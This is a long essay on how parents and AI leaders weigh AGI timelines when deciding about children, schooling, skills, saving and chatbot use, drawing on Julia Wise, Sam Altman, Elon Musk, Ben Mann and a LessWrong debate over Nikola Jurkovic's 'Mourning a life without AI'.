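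Wise is a former social worker. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Liaison* page, she looks after the wellbeing of people in effective altruism, and members in difficult situations can go to her for help. From 2017 to 2020 she was president of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity.

Wise used to think of the future of AI as either doom or no doom. Interviews with the historian Ian Morris and with Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, made her think more about what kind of change might come. The possibilities in Garfinkel's interview included a world where people don't really have jobs, worse political conflicts, and powerful AI systems that behave unexpectedly. When Wise imagines her children as adults, she mostly pictures them going to college and having jobs, "but with better phones". She finds it hard to picture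 the alternatives, such as AI killing many people, a series of wars and pandemics, or a utopia where people live as computer simulations. She gives no probabilities for any of them.

### Shoemakers and prophets

Wise is afraid of making two opposite mistakes. The families around her are raising children to do well in school, get into a good college and have a career, and she thinks that path will very likely change a lot during her children's lives. To her, this feels like training good blacksmiths or shoemakers in 1750, when factories were on their way. But she adds that it would have been premature to stop teaching those trades in 1750, because machines took a while to replace them. History is also full of millenarian groups who wrongly believed that the world was about to end or change completely, and she doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who leaves her children unprepared for a fairly normal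 life.

The history of shoemaking supports her point. Lyman Blake patented his machine for stitching soles in 1858, long after a boy who began his apprenticeship at 14 in 1750 would have died. Weavers had much less time. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and about 43,000 by 1850. A boy who learned to weave at 14 in 1820 saw most of the trade disappear before he was 45, and wages had fallen long before that.

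AI may spread faster than the power loom did. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to get from doing 90% of knowledge jobs to clearly outthinking the best human minds in nine fields out of ten, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten. He also thinks the smarter AI will probably arrive before the earlier kind has finished spreading through the economy. If he is right, a teenager today may find that many office jobs still exist years after AI became able to do them. That might justify getting a degree, but probably not planning on a 40-year career.

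The commenter who brought up Harold Camping in Yoreth's thread was worried about the other mistake. Camping dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and put Judgment Day 7,000 years later, on 21 May 2011. National Public Radio interviewed a young couple who had quit their jobs, moved to Florida with their baby daughter and budgeted to run out of money by that date. They were expecting a second child in June. Only near certainty could justify this plan, because even a 10% chance that Camping was wrong meant they would need money for two children.

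The comparison is a good warning that people who mostly talk to others with the same belief can become surer of it than the evidence justifies. Camping had also named an earlier date, in 1994, and AI forecasters have moved their dates several times.

It is much weaker as evidence about AI. Camping's listeners could test his prediction only on the day itself, but AI forecasts imply earlier events that anyone can check. If AI companies still depended on human programmers in 2035, Kokotajlo's forecasts would have failed, whatever happened to humanity afterwards. The forecasters also mostly give ranges rather than a guaranteed date. Every past prediction of human extinction was wrong, but that would be true in any world where people were still around to notice. Predictions of radical change don't have this problem, and some came true. Someone who expected in 1750 that machines would transform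 most people's work would have been right, though early.

AGI could also be delayed for unhappy reasons. One parent who replied to Wise thought that an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would set AI back by at least five years and perhaps twenty. If AGI arrived five years later than the median Metaculus forecast, a child born in 2026 would be nine at the time instead of four.

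### Whether it is fair to the children

Wise finds the worry about creating short lives very unintuitive. She believes most children are having a pretty good time by age one, so she thinks even five, ten or 20 years of life would be very worthwhile for hers. As evidence, she cites some researchers' finding that happiness follows a U-shaped curve, highest when people are young and when they are old.

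A commenter replied that other analyses show happiness simply falling with age. Wise's point would still hold, because children would be among the happiest either way. The bigger problem is that these studies mostly survey adults, so they provide little evidence about how happy a six-year-old is.

She also reports that her older children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Later in the essay, she writes that her children don't really grasp anything worse than the Covid-19 pandemic. So their answer is good evidence that they enjoy their lives, but only weak evidence that they have weighed an early death against never being born.

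Wise recalls that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether they could have a child despite the risk of nuclear war. "Fortunately for my friend, the priest said yes," she writes. A commenter objected that if priests had said no, couples might have had their babies in the 1990s instead. A child born then could have been as glad of that answer as Wise's friend can be of the yes. The priest's answer also looks wise partly because there was no nuclear war.

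Wise assumes that the worst outcome is death, not a dystopia or torture. She admits she hasn't properly thought this through, and tells anyone undecided to think about it more. Her essay therefore doesn't answer the s-risk objection.

Wise treats the effect on a parent's work as a separate question. She thinks it's acceptable for people to make big personal decisions as they like even if their work suffers, and also acceptable for them to care more about their work than their personal lives. She doesn't really believe that parenting makes people more productive, especially mothers, while Mowshowitz is more hopeful. But she thinks it would be corrosive if forgoing children became a sign of dedication in a field. She mentions spending a lot of money on childcare as one compromise.

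### School

Wise's children go to the local public school. In the essay she guessed from her family's experience of the pandemic that they wouldn't be happier out of school, even if it turned out to be useless. She gave fuller reasons in *Why we're still doing normal school* (2025), where she called it "pretty absurd" that schools are essentially preparing her children for 2019. Her ideal for them would be an able tutor, a flexible timetable and plenty of time outdoors.

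Wise keeps her children in school mainly because the other children are there. Homeschooled children have more free time, but hers mostly want to spend free time with friends, who are in school or in organised programmes. When schools were closed in the pandemic, one of her children had to draw things she loved for her first-grade class, and she drew her classmates as little heads on a screen.

Her other main reason is that she and her husband, Jeff Kaufman, value their jobs. A good tutor would probably cost much more than any nanny they have had. Wise notes that people who discuss children's autonomy rarely ask who will leave a job to support it. She adds that the local school suits her children and that her oldest was 11, so she had no experience parenting a child past elementary school.

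Mowshowitz is much harsher about schools than Wise. In *Childhood and Education 9: School is Hell*, he argues that school isn't about learning, and that children learn mathematics by experimenting and playing, while lectures are relatively a waste of time. Wise could agree with most of this, since she already thinks classrooms are inefficient. School also gives children company and lets parents work, which are good reasons for it whenever AGI arrives. Short timelines weaken the case for school most when a child hates it and the parents put up with that for the sake of the child's later career.

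For parents who do care about their child's career, uncertainty makes school less valuable but rarely worthless. Suppose they see a 40% chance that qualifications will still matter when their child grows up. The expected career benefit of school is then 40% of what it would be in an ordinary world, which is still a lot to give up. A week's trip, by comparison, takes five days out of an American school year of about 180, or less than 3%, and the child can catch up. So Wise's choice to travel more, even when it means missing school, makes sense whether or not qualifications still matter, while taking the children out altogether would be a gamble that they won't.

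The balance is harder to strike for older children. An American who started college in 2026 and wanted to be a doctor would finish training in 2037 at the earliest, after four years of college, four of medical school and three of hospital training. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI falls in that student's first term of medical school. Wise hadn't looked into which careers are hardest to automate, but thought that would be worth doing when children are teenagers or young adults.

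### Skills and chatbots

Wise thinks that in many futures, nothing parents teach will make much difference, or the useful skills will be too strange to predict. So she plans for the futures where some skills matter and people can roughly guess which ones.

If things go well, she expects AI to do most jobs better than people. The exceptions might be work where customers want a human for aesthetic reasons, such as live music, and physical work that robots can't yet do well, such as nursing. Her 2025 list of what will keep its value mostly covers life outside work, including planning and carrying out projects, friendship, handling conflict, judging which information is reliable, music, sport, cooking and gardening. She had in mind a world where people live on a basic income and many play a lot of video games, and she wanted her children to have other options. Nearly everything on the list would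 still be useful if she is wrong about AI.

Other parents were more willing to choose particular skills to teach. One wrote that the only useful education they could give their children was teaching them to build and repair things, because they expected jobs that need both brains and dexterity to last longest. Another reader of the essay doubted such advice because people 30 years earlier would probably have recommended the opposite. A father of four sons aged 12 to 20 thought prediction was hopeless. His own job hadn't existed when he was their age, and his parents had trusted him to explore when he spent hours at a computer in the late 1980s.

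A commenter suggested preparing children to have only one child themselves. The commenter reasoned that if jobs disappear and families live off their grandparents' money, people may have to settle for smaller families, and would be happier if they expected it. After someone replied that this relied on a lot of assumptions, the commenter instead suggested teaching children to be flexible about their life plans, which is much easier to defend.

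The sharpest disagreement was about letting children use AI. Some parents Wise knows encourage it so that their children will be "AI-native". She thought the benefit wasn't worth the risk that a child would fall in love with an AI or get into some other "weird headspace". One parent who replied kept theirs away from chatbots and image generators because they thought a child who is proud of a drawing gains nothing from making a picture in seconds. Another parent's eight-year-old loved using ChatGPT as a tutor when he struggled with mathematics or English.

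Soulaiman Itani, an AI developer from outside the safety community, takes a position between these. According to Newser's *AI Developer* (2025), a summary of his New York Times article, he worries that chatbots give children easy answers they haven't earned, and plans to let his four-year-old son use them later, with guidance. Waiting probably does a small child little harm, since the chatbots of 2025 will be long out of date by the time a four-year-old looks for work.

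### Money and time

In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), published the same month as Wise's essay, Kaufman disagreed with people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect either a utopia or extinction. Like Yampolskiy, he thinks the chance of needing the money in old age is worth planning for, and he adds that Americans have several ways to withdraw it sooner. Some people in effective altruism don't pay into pensions, as the title of the forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* indicates. Kaufman replied there that colleges often ignore parents' retirement savings when awarding financial aid, so the accounts can help a family long before anyone retires.

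The parent who recommended repair skills wanted to save for a very different future. That parent expects that if human labour loses its value, people will be less able to improve their lives through effort, and inherited wealth will matter more again. Savings and social status would then be among the most useful things to leave a child. So parents have reason to save whether they expect an ordinary future or an unequal, automated one, and saving is pointless only if the future brings utopia or extinction.

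Wise also tries to live a little more as if life might be short. She is leaning towards "more grasshopper, less ant", with more hugs and more things her children find fun. The phrase refers to Aesop's fable, in which the ant stores food for the winter while the grasshopper sings. The family also got kittens. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* that they still save for retirement but spend more freely and throw more parties with loved ones.

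Wise ends with a 1948 passage in which C. S. Lewis hopes that if the atomic bomb comes, people will be working, reading or bathing their children instead of huddling in fear. She thinks the passage gives too little weight to the need to prevent the disaster, but still finds it useful. A commenter wondered what the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would have thought of it. Many of them lived for decades with injuries and illness, and the passage is less consoling to a parent who fears that kind of future more than a quick death.

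### What to tell the children

Wise tells her children "not a lot" about the danger. One of them became interested in human extinction after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI and a bit more about engineered diseases and other biological risks. The children seem to worry more about climate change and the loss of panda habitats because they have heard more about those outside the family.

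One father who replied thought parents should behave, as far as is realistic, as if they already lived in a utopia. He would still mention the dangers, since children enjoy scary fairy tales. That may work for a six-year-old, who can treat the dangers as a story, but not for a teenager who reads the news. Wise was able to tell her children little about AI in 2024 partly because few other people were talking to them about it. The fear has since spread well beyond the AI safety community, so children whose parents keep quiet may first hear about it from classmates.

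## Sam Altman and other AI company leaders on their own children

Julia Wise can prepare her children for AGI but has little influence over when it arrives or how safe it is. Leaders of AI companies have a great deal of influence over both, and several have talked publicly about their own children. Sam Altman has probably said the most about what AI will mean for his.

### What Altman has said since January 2025

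In January 2025, a few weeks before the birth of his first child, Altman said on *Re:Thinking*, the psychologist Adam Grant's podcast, that his child would never be smarter than AI, and then asked "who really cares?" Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter*, reported that Altman thought this would seem natural to children and weird only to people living through the transition.

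Altman's son was born in February. In a Bloomberg interview a few months later, he said he had felt a "neurochemical change" within the first hour and that fatherhood had rewired all his priorities. The interviewer, Emily Chang, asked whether it had also changed his view of his work. He replied that many people had told him they were happy he was having a child because they thought he would make better decisions for humanity (Smith, 2025, *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he’s a dad now*). He said he had really wanted to get it right before he became a father, and still did.

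That June, on the first episode of OpenAI's podcast, Altman said his children would grow up "vastly more capable" than his generation and very good at using AI. He also expected some people to form unhealthy attachments to chatbots (Freedman, 2025, *OpenAI CEO says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'*). In July he told the comedian Theo Von that his son probably wouldn't go to college. In August, on the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath's podcast, he called falling birth rates a problem and hoped AGI would allow people to have more children.

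By February 2026 Altman and his husband were expecting a second child. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine has ‘fallen to* (Munis, 2026) reports that he told Forbes parenthood was "significantly underhyped". NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Reveals The "Strangest And Best" Part Of His* (2026) covers an October post on X in which he wrote that the strangest and best part of his day was hanging up after a call full of high-stakes decisions and walking in the door a minute later to small children who wanted to play. At Thanksgiving he posted another unusually personal message about his family, which Stoian (2026) described in the Romanian article *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*.

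Altman doesn't seem to have said publicly whether his expectations about AGI affected when he had children or ever made him hesitate. Having two children doesn't prove that he thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, since some people in Yoreth's thread thought one was likely and had children anyway.

### Whether his children will mind

Altman illustrated his view with the history of chess, in which computers lost to people, then beat them, and then lost to people working with computers. The last part is out of date. Chess programs kept improving until a human partner added little or nothing, so the example offers little comfort to a child who hopes to earn a living by working alongside AI.

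Chess is evidence that people can enjoy an activity in which machines outclass them. Millions of children play it although a phone can beat the world champion. But few of them expect to earn a living from it, and professionals make money because spectators like watching people play. Someone who trained as a translator and can't find work has lost a way to earn a living as well as the chance to be the best.

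Altman has felt some of this himself. According to *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025), he told Von that he briefly felt useless when GPT-5, then unreleased, perfectly answered a question he couldn't. He could reply that his son, unlike him, is growing up with such machines and so won't feel this way. That is plausible, since few people who grew up with calculators feel humiliated by them.

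Altman's son will also have financial security that most children lack. Munis reports that Altman has a $27 million home in San Francisco and a $15.7 million ranch. If AI removes most jobs, his family won't depend on wages, so his son can worry less about being outmatched than a bookkeeper's son can. Altman described two possible economies to Von. In one, powerful AI is free and makes everybody richer. In the other, the gains go to its owners, and he thought society would have to find a new way to share wealth, perhaps by giving everyone a stake in what AI produces. No government has done this, so parents can't yet count on it.

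### Whether they will be more capable

When Altman says that children will be more capable, he could mean with AI's help or without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured both in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

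So a child can become more capable in both senses or in only one, depending on how the tool is designed and how the child uses it. Ying Xu, who studies education at Harvard, draws a similar distinction for younger children. According to Freedman, Xu thinks an AI companion that asks questions can improve vocabulary and comprehension, but that AI can't fully reproduce the conversations with people that children need to develop.

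If AI is always available and reliable, what people can do without it may matter less. Altman said on Re:Thinking that working out which questions to ask would matter more than working out the answers. But a child who knows little about a subject will struggle to ask good questions about it, or to notice when an answer is wrong.

Altman's prediction about college is vague. He said education would be fundamentally different by the time his son turns 18, which will be in early 2043, more than 12 years after the median Metaculus date for AGI. Almost any large change to universities would fit that. Altman left Stanford without a degree, and his son won't need one to get by, so even if the prediction comes true for his son, it may be weak evidence about other children.

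### Abundance and birth rates

Altman's hope that AGI will let people have more children is easier to test than his other claims, because economists and demographers have decades of data on what happens to births when people get richer.

The long-run record is evidence against his view. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and about 0.75 in 2024, while income per person rose more than twentyfold. Births have also fallen as incomes rose in most other countries, though usually less steeply. *Advances in Development Reverse Fertility Declines* (2009), by Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari, found that births rose slightly with further development in the most developed countries. Hampton Gaddy (2021) repeated the comparison with another decade of data and found that the rebound had disappeared.

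Higher wages, however, have opposing effects on family size. Parents can afford more, but every hour they spend on a child costs them more in lost pay. In the 1960s, the economists Gary Becker and Jacob Mincer used this to explain small families. AGI might separate the two effects if it made people rich without raising their wages.

If a couple earns $100,000 a year, spends $17,000 of it on a child (roughly the Brookings figure spread over 18 years), and loses another $20,000 in pay because one of them works less, the child costs them 37% of their income. If ordinary economic growth doubles their wages and they spend twice as much on the child, their lost pay doubles too, and the child still costs 37%. But if AI has taken their jobs and they receive $200,000 a year as their share of what it produces, they lose no pay, and spending $34,000 on the child takes only 17% of their income. On these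 invented numbers, Altman's kind of abundance makes a child less than half as expensive relative to income.

Windfalls come closer to that situation than wages do. *Are Children "Normal"?* (2013), by Dan Black and colleagues, found that births increased in the Appalachian coal region in the 1970s, when rising energy prices sharply raised men's earnings. *Fortunate Families?* (2023), by David Cesarini and colleagues, found that men who won large sums in Swedish lotteries became more likely to marry and had more children. It found no clear effect on how many children women winners had.

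The Swedish result suggests that money helps men partly by making them more attractive as partners. A payment to everybody wouldn't do that, because no man would become richer than his rivals. Universal abundance might have a smaller effect than a lottery win, and the lottery had little effect on women.

Many people who don't have children also give reasons that money can't fix. For a 2024 report, the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults under 50 who had no children and thought they were unlikely to have any. Not wanting children was a major reason for 57%, and 36% said they couldn't afford them, though people could give more than one reason. Abundance would mainly help the second group. It would also give everyone more free time, but people could spend that time on travel, games and perhaps AI companions instead of children.

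Altman's two claims are also in tension. Governments worry about falling birth rates mostly because fewer workers will have to support more retired people. If AGI does most of the work, that problem largely goes away, which is why Wiblin told Rodriguez that he didn't worry about it. Altman can still regret that people have fewer children than they want, but that is a different problem from a shrinking workforce.

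His hope also gives couples a reason to wait to have children, but a woman who is 36 in 2026 would be at least 40 by the median Metaculus date for AGI, and any wealth from AGI would reach her later than that.

### A podcast for the school run

In a post on X on 31 July 2026, Altman suggested a "cool use case" for ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users. Parents could connect it to their family calendars, tell it what their children liked, and have it make a podcast for each morning's drive to school, with news such as a child's football match or birthday.

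*Sam Altman says a 'cool use case' for ChatGPT is a daily* (Van Leuven, 2026) reported that some of the mocking replies got far more likes than the post itself. Alex Hirsch, who created the cartoon *Gravity Falls*, asked why parents didn't just talk to their children. International Business Times' *Sam Altman Draws Online Backlash for Suggesting Parents Use ChatGPT to Make* reported that other people thought the idea could be useful on long car trips or help parents make information more engaging.

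The Financial Times columnist Robert Shrimsley walked his children to school every morning and stretched the time out for as long as they would let him. In *Can AI improve my parenting?*, he admitted that he had also put them in front of a Baby Mozart DVD when he needed half an hour's peace. He objected less to giving parents a break than to seeing the school run as a task to hand over. He thought people who want to take humans out of the picture controlled too much of AI development.

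The critics concluded a lot from one post, but they were right about the school run. The podcast would save the parent no time, since someone still has to drive, and it would fill a part of the day when parent and child have little to do except talk. Altman's suggestion fell short of the standard he gave in a second post the next day, when he wrote that people want AI to give them time back or improve the time they spend together, not to come between them.

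The post was mainly an advertisement. Altman's older child was about 18 months old, so the school run and football match did not come from his own mornings. OpenAI has reason to advertise to parents. Van Leuven cites an investor's estimate that American mothers control about $2.4 trillion of spending a year, and UnHerd (2026) argued that AI labs need far more ordinary users to pay for their computing.

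The same interest affects how much weight to give Altman's other praise of ChatGPT. He has said he used it constantly in the first weeks after the birth, and he told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that he couldn't imagine having worked out how to raise a newborn without it. He probably did find it useful, as many new parents do. But he immediately conceded that people had managed before, and he probably wouldn't tell a television audience if a book would have worked as well.

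Altman's remarks about small children are more convincing because they discourage people from using his product. In April 2026, Laurie Segall, host of the podcast Mostly Human, told him that he was in a sense raising her son too, since his technology would be part of the boy's life. Altman said he hoped she wasn't letting her son use it yet. He wouldn't let his own son use it "for a while" and wanted him to play in the dirt for now, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her*. But the advice does little harm to OpenAI's business, because its terms already require users to be at least 13.

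He was even firmer about iPads and algorithmic feeds. In September he said he wouldn't let his children near short-form video, which he called dangerous though not inherently evil (Kresak, 2026, *‘I wouldn’t let my kids near that’*). That remark also did OpenAI little harm, because the company had already closed Sora, its AI video service.

Technology executives were restricting their children's screens long before AGI seemed close. Steve Jobs told a reporter in 2010 that his children hadn't used the iPad, according to Fortune (2026). Segall told Altman that she resented people who build technology and send their own children to schools without it. The charge of hypocrisy applies less to Altman than to some other executives, because he gives other parents the same advice. But these restrictions don't show what the executives think about AGI, since a parent can worry about a toddler using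 an iPad and still expect superintelligence to go very well.

### Musk, Mann and Clark

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, fears AI but fears falling birth rates more. In July 2022 he joked on X that he was doing his best to help with the "underpopulation crisis", and called a collapsing birth rate by far the biggest danger to civilisation. At a conference in March 2024, he estimated the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10% or 20%.

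It is hard to see how both rankings can be right. American women have about 1.6 children each, and about 2.1 would keep the population steady without immigration. At 1.6, each generation is about a quarter smaller than the last. After four generations, or more than a century, each generation would be about a third the size of today's. That would be a huge change, but there would be plenty of time to respond. A 10% chance of losing everyone, perhaps within decades, looks like the greater danger. Musk might answer that the risk from AI is only a possibility, while births are already falling. But if AI takes over most work, as he expects, a smaller population could still keep civilisation running.

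Musk also thinks AI will raise the birth rate. He predicted this on X in August 2025, admitting that it was counter-intuitive, and added that his side would program AI that way. He didn't explain how. Altman's version of the argument includes a mechanism, since people with more money and time could have more children. Musk's would require AI to influence a very private decision, and many people would object to a company attempting that even if they wanted more children themselves.

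Musk sounds less confident when he talks about his children's working lives. When David Faber asked him on CNBC in May 2023 what he would tell them about choosing a career, he said they should follow what they find interesting or fulfilling. He added that he found it dispiriting to think too hard about a world where AI does every job better, and that he had to suspend his disbelief to stay motivated. In late 2025 he told Kamath that his older sons agreed AI would probably make their skills unnecessary but still wanted to go to college. Their plans may be a better guide to the future of college than Altman's prediction, because they are old enough to choose.

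Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, sounds more like Wise than like Musk. On Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, he said 10 or 20 years earlier he would have tried to get his daughter into the best schools and every kind of activity. He no longer thought that would matter, and mostly wanted her to be happy, thoughtful, curious and kind. She went to a Montessori school, where children choose much of their own work. In the same interview, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2028 at about 50%, and the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI between 0 and 10%.

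Mann's view of education follows more directly from his timeline than Altman's does from his. If superintelligence is likely to arrive before a child finishes primary school, it makes sense not to worry about university admissions. Like Wise's list of skills, the qualities Mann hopes for would also help in a world without superintelligence. But an Anthropic founder's child can get by in that world without an impressive school record.

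The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, has said he restricts his young child's use of YouTube because its algorithm alarmed him. Like Altman's rule about feeds, the restriction concerns a technology that already exists.

Alexandr Wang wants to wait for brain implants before having children. He is unusual in this group because he bases the timing on a forecast about technology. Musk and Mann mostly talk about how to raise the children they already have.

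### Whether a child changes the decisions

The people who congratulated Altman were assuming that a parent takes more care with the future. This assumption holds only if having a child changes what a person cares about or how much risk they accept, and if that change affects what they do at work.

In April 2026, Altman said that people often asked whether fatherhood made him feel more responsible for not destroying the world. According to World Journal's *不讓小孩玩iPad…OpenAI執行長奧特曼*, he answered no, because avoiding that had always been his top priority. His answer isn't strong evidence that nothing changed, since saying yes would have suggested that he had cared too little before.

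Katja Görlitz and Marcus Tamm (2020) used a large German survey that questions the same people every year, and found that men and women became less willing to take risks around the time they had their first child. The change began before the birth, was largest soon after it, and faded as the child grew. If Altman is typical, fatherhood may have made him more cautious for a few years. Those could be important years for AI, since the median Metaculus forecast has AGI arriving when his older child is five.

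The second step is much less certain. Gregory Thomas and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea, that having a child makes people do more to protect the environment, by following British adults before and after a first birth. New parents did slightly less for the environment in some ways, and only those who were already very concerned about it came to want to do more. New parents have less time, and they may care more about their own family.

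Studies of how having children affects company bosses give mixed results. Henrik Cronqvist and Frank Yu found in *Shaped by Their Daughters* (2017) that large American companies whose chief executives had a daughter scored about 9% higher on ratings of social responsibility. But Michael Dahl, Cristian Dezső and David Gaddis Ross found in *Fatherhood and Managerial Style* (2012) that male chief executives in Denmark generally paid their employees less after having a child, though a first-born daughter had the opposite effect. One explanation is that new fathers kept more of the company's money for their own families, which gives some reason to doubt that a leader's love for his children will extend to everyone else's.

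Unlike a Danish executive's child, who doesn't live on the employees' low pay, an AI company leader's child shares the risk of extinction with every other child. This gives the leader a personal reason to be careful. But if the leader believes a rival would build the same system less safely, caring more about the child is also a reason to go faster. Musk was already a father in March 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

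Altman's public record since the birth is mixed. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. In May 2025, three months into fatherhood, he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release such systems. By then the government, the competition and OpenAI's own interests had all changed, so the shift shouldn't be attributed to fatherhood.

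Sora is a closer test, because Altman told Segall that fatherhood had hugely changed how he felt about algorithmic feeds and iPads for small children. In September 2025, when his son was seven months old, OpenAI launched Sora as an app with a feed of short AI-made videos, although Altman acknowledged at the time that such feeds could be addictive. The app wasn't for toddlers. He had shut it down by the time of Segall's interview, according to the notes for her *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*, but fatherhood may not have been the reason.

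In August 2026, UnHerd noted that Altman had become more willing to slow development in order to work with Washington. His well-wishers had hoped for this kind of change, but it came as OpenAI's unreleased Astra model was solving long-standing problems in mathematics, which would give a chief executive reason to slow down whether or not he had children.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the company, such as notes from a meeting where Altman gave up something valuable and mentioned his children, before any reporter asked. He may have produced something similar in the letters he used to write to his son about his work, so that his son could one day read what he had been thinking. Munis reports that Altman stopped when he realised that lawyers could demand the letters in a lawsuit.

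## Family plans in the 2025 post "Mourning a life without AI"

Nikola Jurkovic, like Altman, expects AGI this decade. Altman expects it to seem natural to his children, but Jurkovic doubts that he will ever have any. In *Mourning a life without AI*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, he described looking at his only pair of winter boots and thinking that he would probably never buy another, because he lives somewhere fairly warm and thought the world as people know it probably wouldn't last more than a decade.

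Jurkovic organised AI safety groups as a student and has since written for METR. When he started university, his median estimate was that AGI was 20 years away. By his final year it had fallen to three years, and it later rose to five.

### The plans he expected to lose

Jurkovic described the usual life plan as school, a job, children, retirement and death. He thought people at one stage would probably not reach the next in a world like the present one. Buying a house, starting a long education and saving for retirement made much less sense to him because they all assume at least another decade of normal life. He mourned the family he had hoped to raise in a world similar to today's.

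He thought it more likely than not that AI would kill everyone within 20 years. He also saw some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, which made his average lifespan across all outcomes enormous. By that measure he was lucky to be alive now. But he wrote that he would be very scared to press a button with a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of sending him to utopia, however good the average looked. Some commenters complained that he had left out futures in which people live for a very long time in misery.

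He thought even utopia might not give him the family he wanted. He supposed technology would let him enter a simulation of the old world and raise children there. But if the simulated children could feel, he thought it would be wrong to make them live in a worse world than the one outside, and if they couldn't, he wasn't excited about raising them. So he didn't expect to have children "in this world or the next".

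That argument covers only simulated children. A commenter asked why Jurkovic wouldn't wait for utopia and have real children, who would probably adapt to it more easily than he would. Another was looking forward to doing that. This commenter didn't want a child sooner because they didn't want to feel helpless to defend a newborn from superintelligence, and thought that caring for one would make it harder to do anything about the danger. Jurkovic's argument doesn't answer people who would wait, except with his wish for a world like the one he grew up in. He also mentioned that when relatives ask him about children, he tells them that people may be growing them in vats by the time he would have had any.

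### "Won't get to" or "don't want to"

Jurkovic's blog had the subtitle "I won't get to raise a family because of AGI". A commenter others in the thread call Nina told him it should begin "I don't want to". She thought that if he tried, he had a better than 90% chance of raising biological children to adulthood in a relatively normal way. She said he might decide against it because the children would live in a very different world, but that his own parents had raised him for a world unlike theirs. She also thought he was very overconfident about superintelligence and extinction.

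Jurkovic answered that they were defining "having a family" differently. For him, it meant at least raising a child from birth to 18, so a catastrophe within about 19 years would stop him. If it meant only raising a child to its first birthday, AI probably wouldn't stop him, since he put the chance of catastrophe in the next two years below 20%. He put the chance of superintelligence within their lifetimes at about 85%, and of catastrophe at about two-thirds.

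Nina replied that the chance of his family dying in the next 20 years was far below 1%. Her very rough estimates were a 1% chance of superintelligence within 20 years and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone within 100 years of being built. Multiplied together, these give 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which adds very little to the ordinary risk of about 1% that a child in a rich country dies before growing up.

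The table shows what their figures imply for three meanings of "having a family". The first two rows include only death from AI as an obstacle.

| Meaning of "having a family" | Jurkovic | Nina |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a child to its first birthday | over 80% | over 99% |
| Raising a child from birth to 18 | roughly 33% to 50% | over 99% |
| Raising a child to 18 in a fairly normal world | unlikely | over 90% |

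The range for Jurkovic in the middle row comes from two of his statements. He said everyone is more likely than not to die within 20 years, which puts the chance of getting through a childhood below about 50%. He also gave a two-thirds chance of catastrophe. If that is the total chance, at least a third of futures escape it, which sets the bottom of the range. He may have meant two-thirds only if superintelligence arrives, in which case the total is 57% and the bottom rises to 43%. Nina said Jurkovic put his chance of raising children to adulthood at 15%, but that is too low. It matches the chance of utopia in his button example and the chance that superintelligence never arrives in their lifetimes, but a child could also reach 18 if superintelligence arrived when the child was 25.

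Her correction of his subtitle fits the post, where he gave reasons for not wanting children in the worlds he expects. It fits his reply less well, because there he described a future that would prevent him from having children even if he wanted them. But no catastrophe had prevented him yet, so he could still try, and by his own figures a child's chance of reaching 18 was not far below the historical average.

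Another commenter defended Jurkovic's use of "can't", arguing that a couple whose genes make it likely that their child will die at three can reasonably say they can't have biological children, though they physically could. People do use "can't" when they have an overwhelming reason not to do something. But that usage fits best when early death is nearly certain, and Jurkovic's figures leave a large chance that the child grows up.

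Nina later explained that she hadn't realised how high his estimate was, and that her main point was that anyone who puts the risk below 50% can expect to raise a family. That is correct as a description of what is likely. But two couples who put the risk at 45% and 55% face nearly the same danger, and it would be odd for that difference alone to decide whether they have a child.

### How much depends on the forecast

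One commenter complained that Nina should have given her numbers at the start. The commenter imagined a man in medieval Norway who hesitates to start a family because a plague is ravaging Europe. Someone reassures him that his parents had worries too, and only later turns out not to believe in the plague. Other people replied that she had disclosed both disagreements in her first comment, and that the Black Death, unlike the AI catastrophe, was real. (It reached Norway in 1349 and probably killed at least half the population.)

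The complaint does show a difference between two of her arguments. Her point that parents have always raised children for a changing world is a good answer to someone who mourns the familiar world, but not to someone who expects everyone to die. Her only argument against that second fear is her low estimate of its likelihood.

Her forecast differs from Jurkovic's on both the chance that superintelligence arrives and the danger if it does, and either difference alone would change the answer. His 85% chance of superintelligence combined with her 5% chance of extinction if it arrives gives a risk of about 4%. Her 1% chance of superintelligence combined with his two-thirds chance of extinction gives a risk under 1%. So, at least as far as extinction is concerned, a couple who think superintelligence would probably be safe can decide about having a child without first settling when it will come.

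Her 1%, which she based partly on intuition from working in the field, is the harder number to defend. A commenter cited a prediction market with 34 traders that gave about a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2035, and the Metaculus medians from October 2026 imply that it will arrive around 2030. Her 5% rests on doubts about a common argument that capable AI systems will pursue a single goal at humanity's expense, and those doubts don't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

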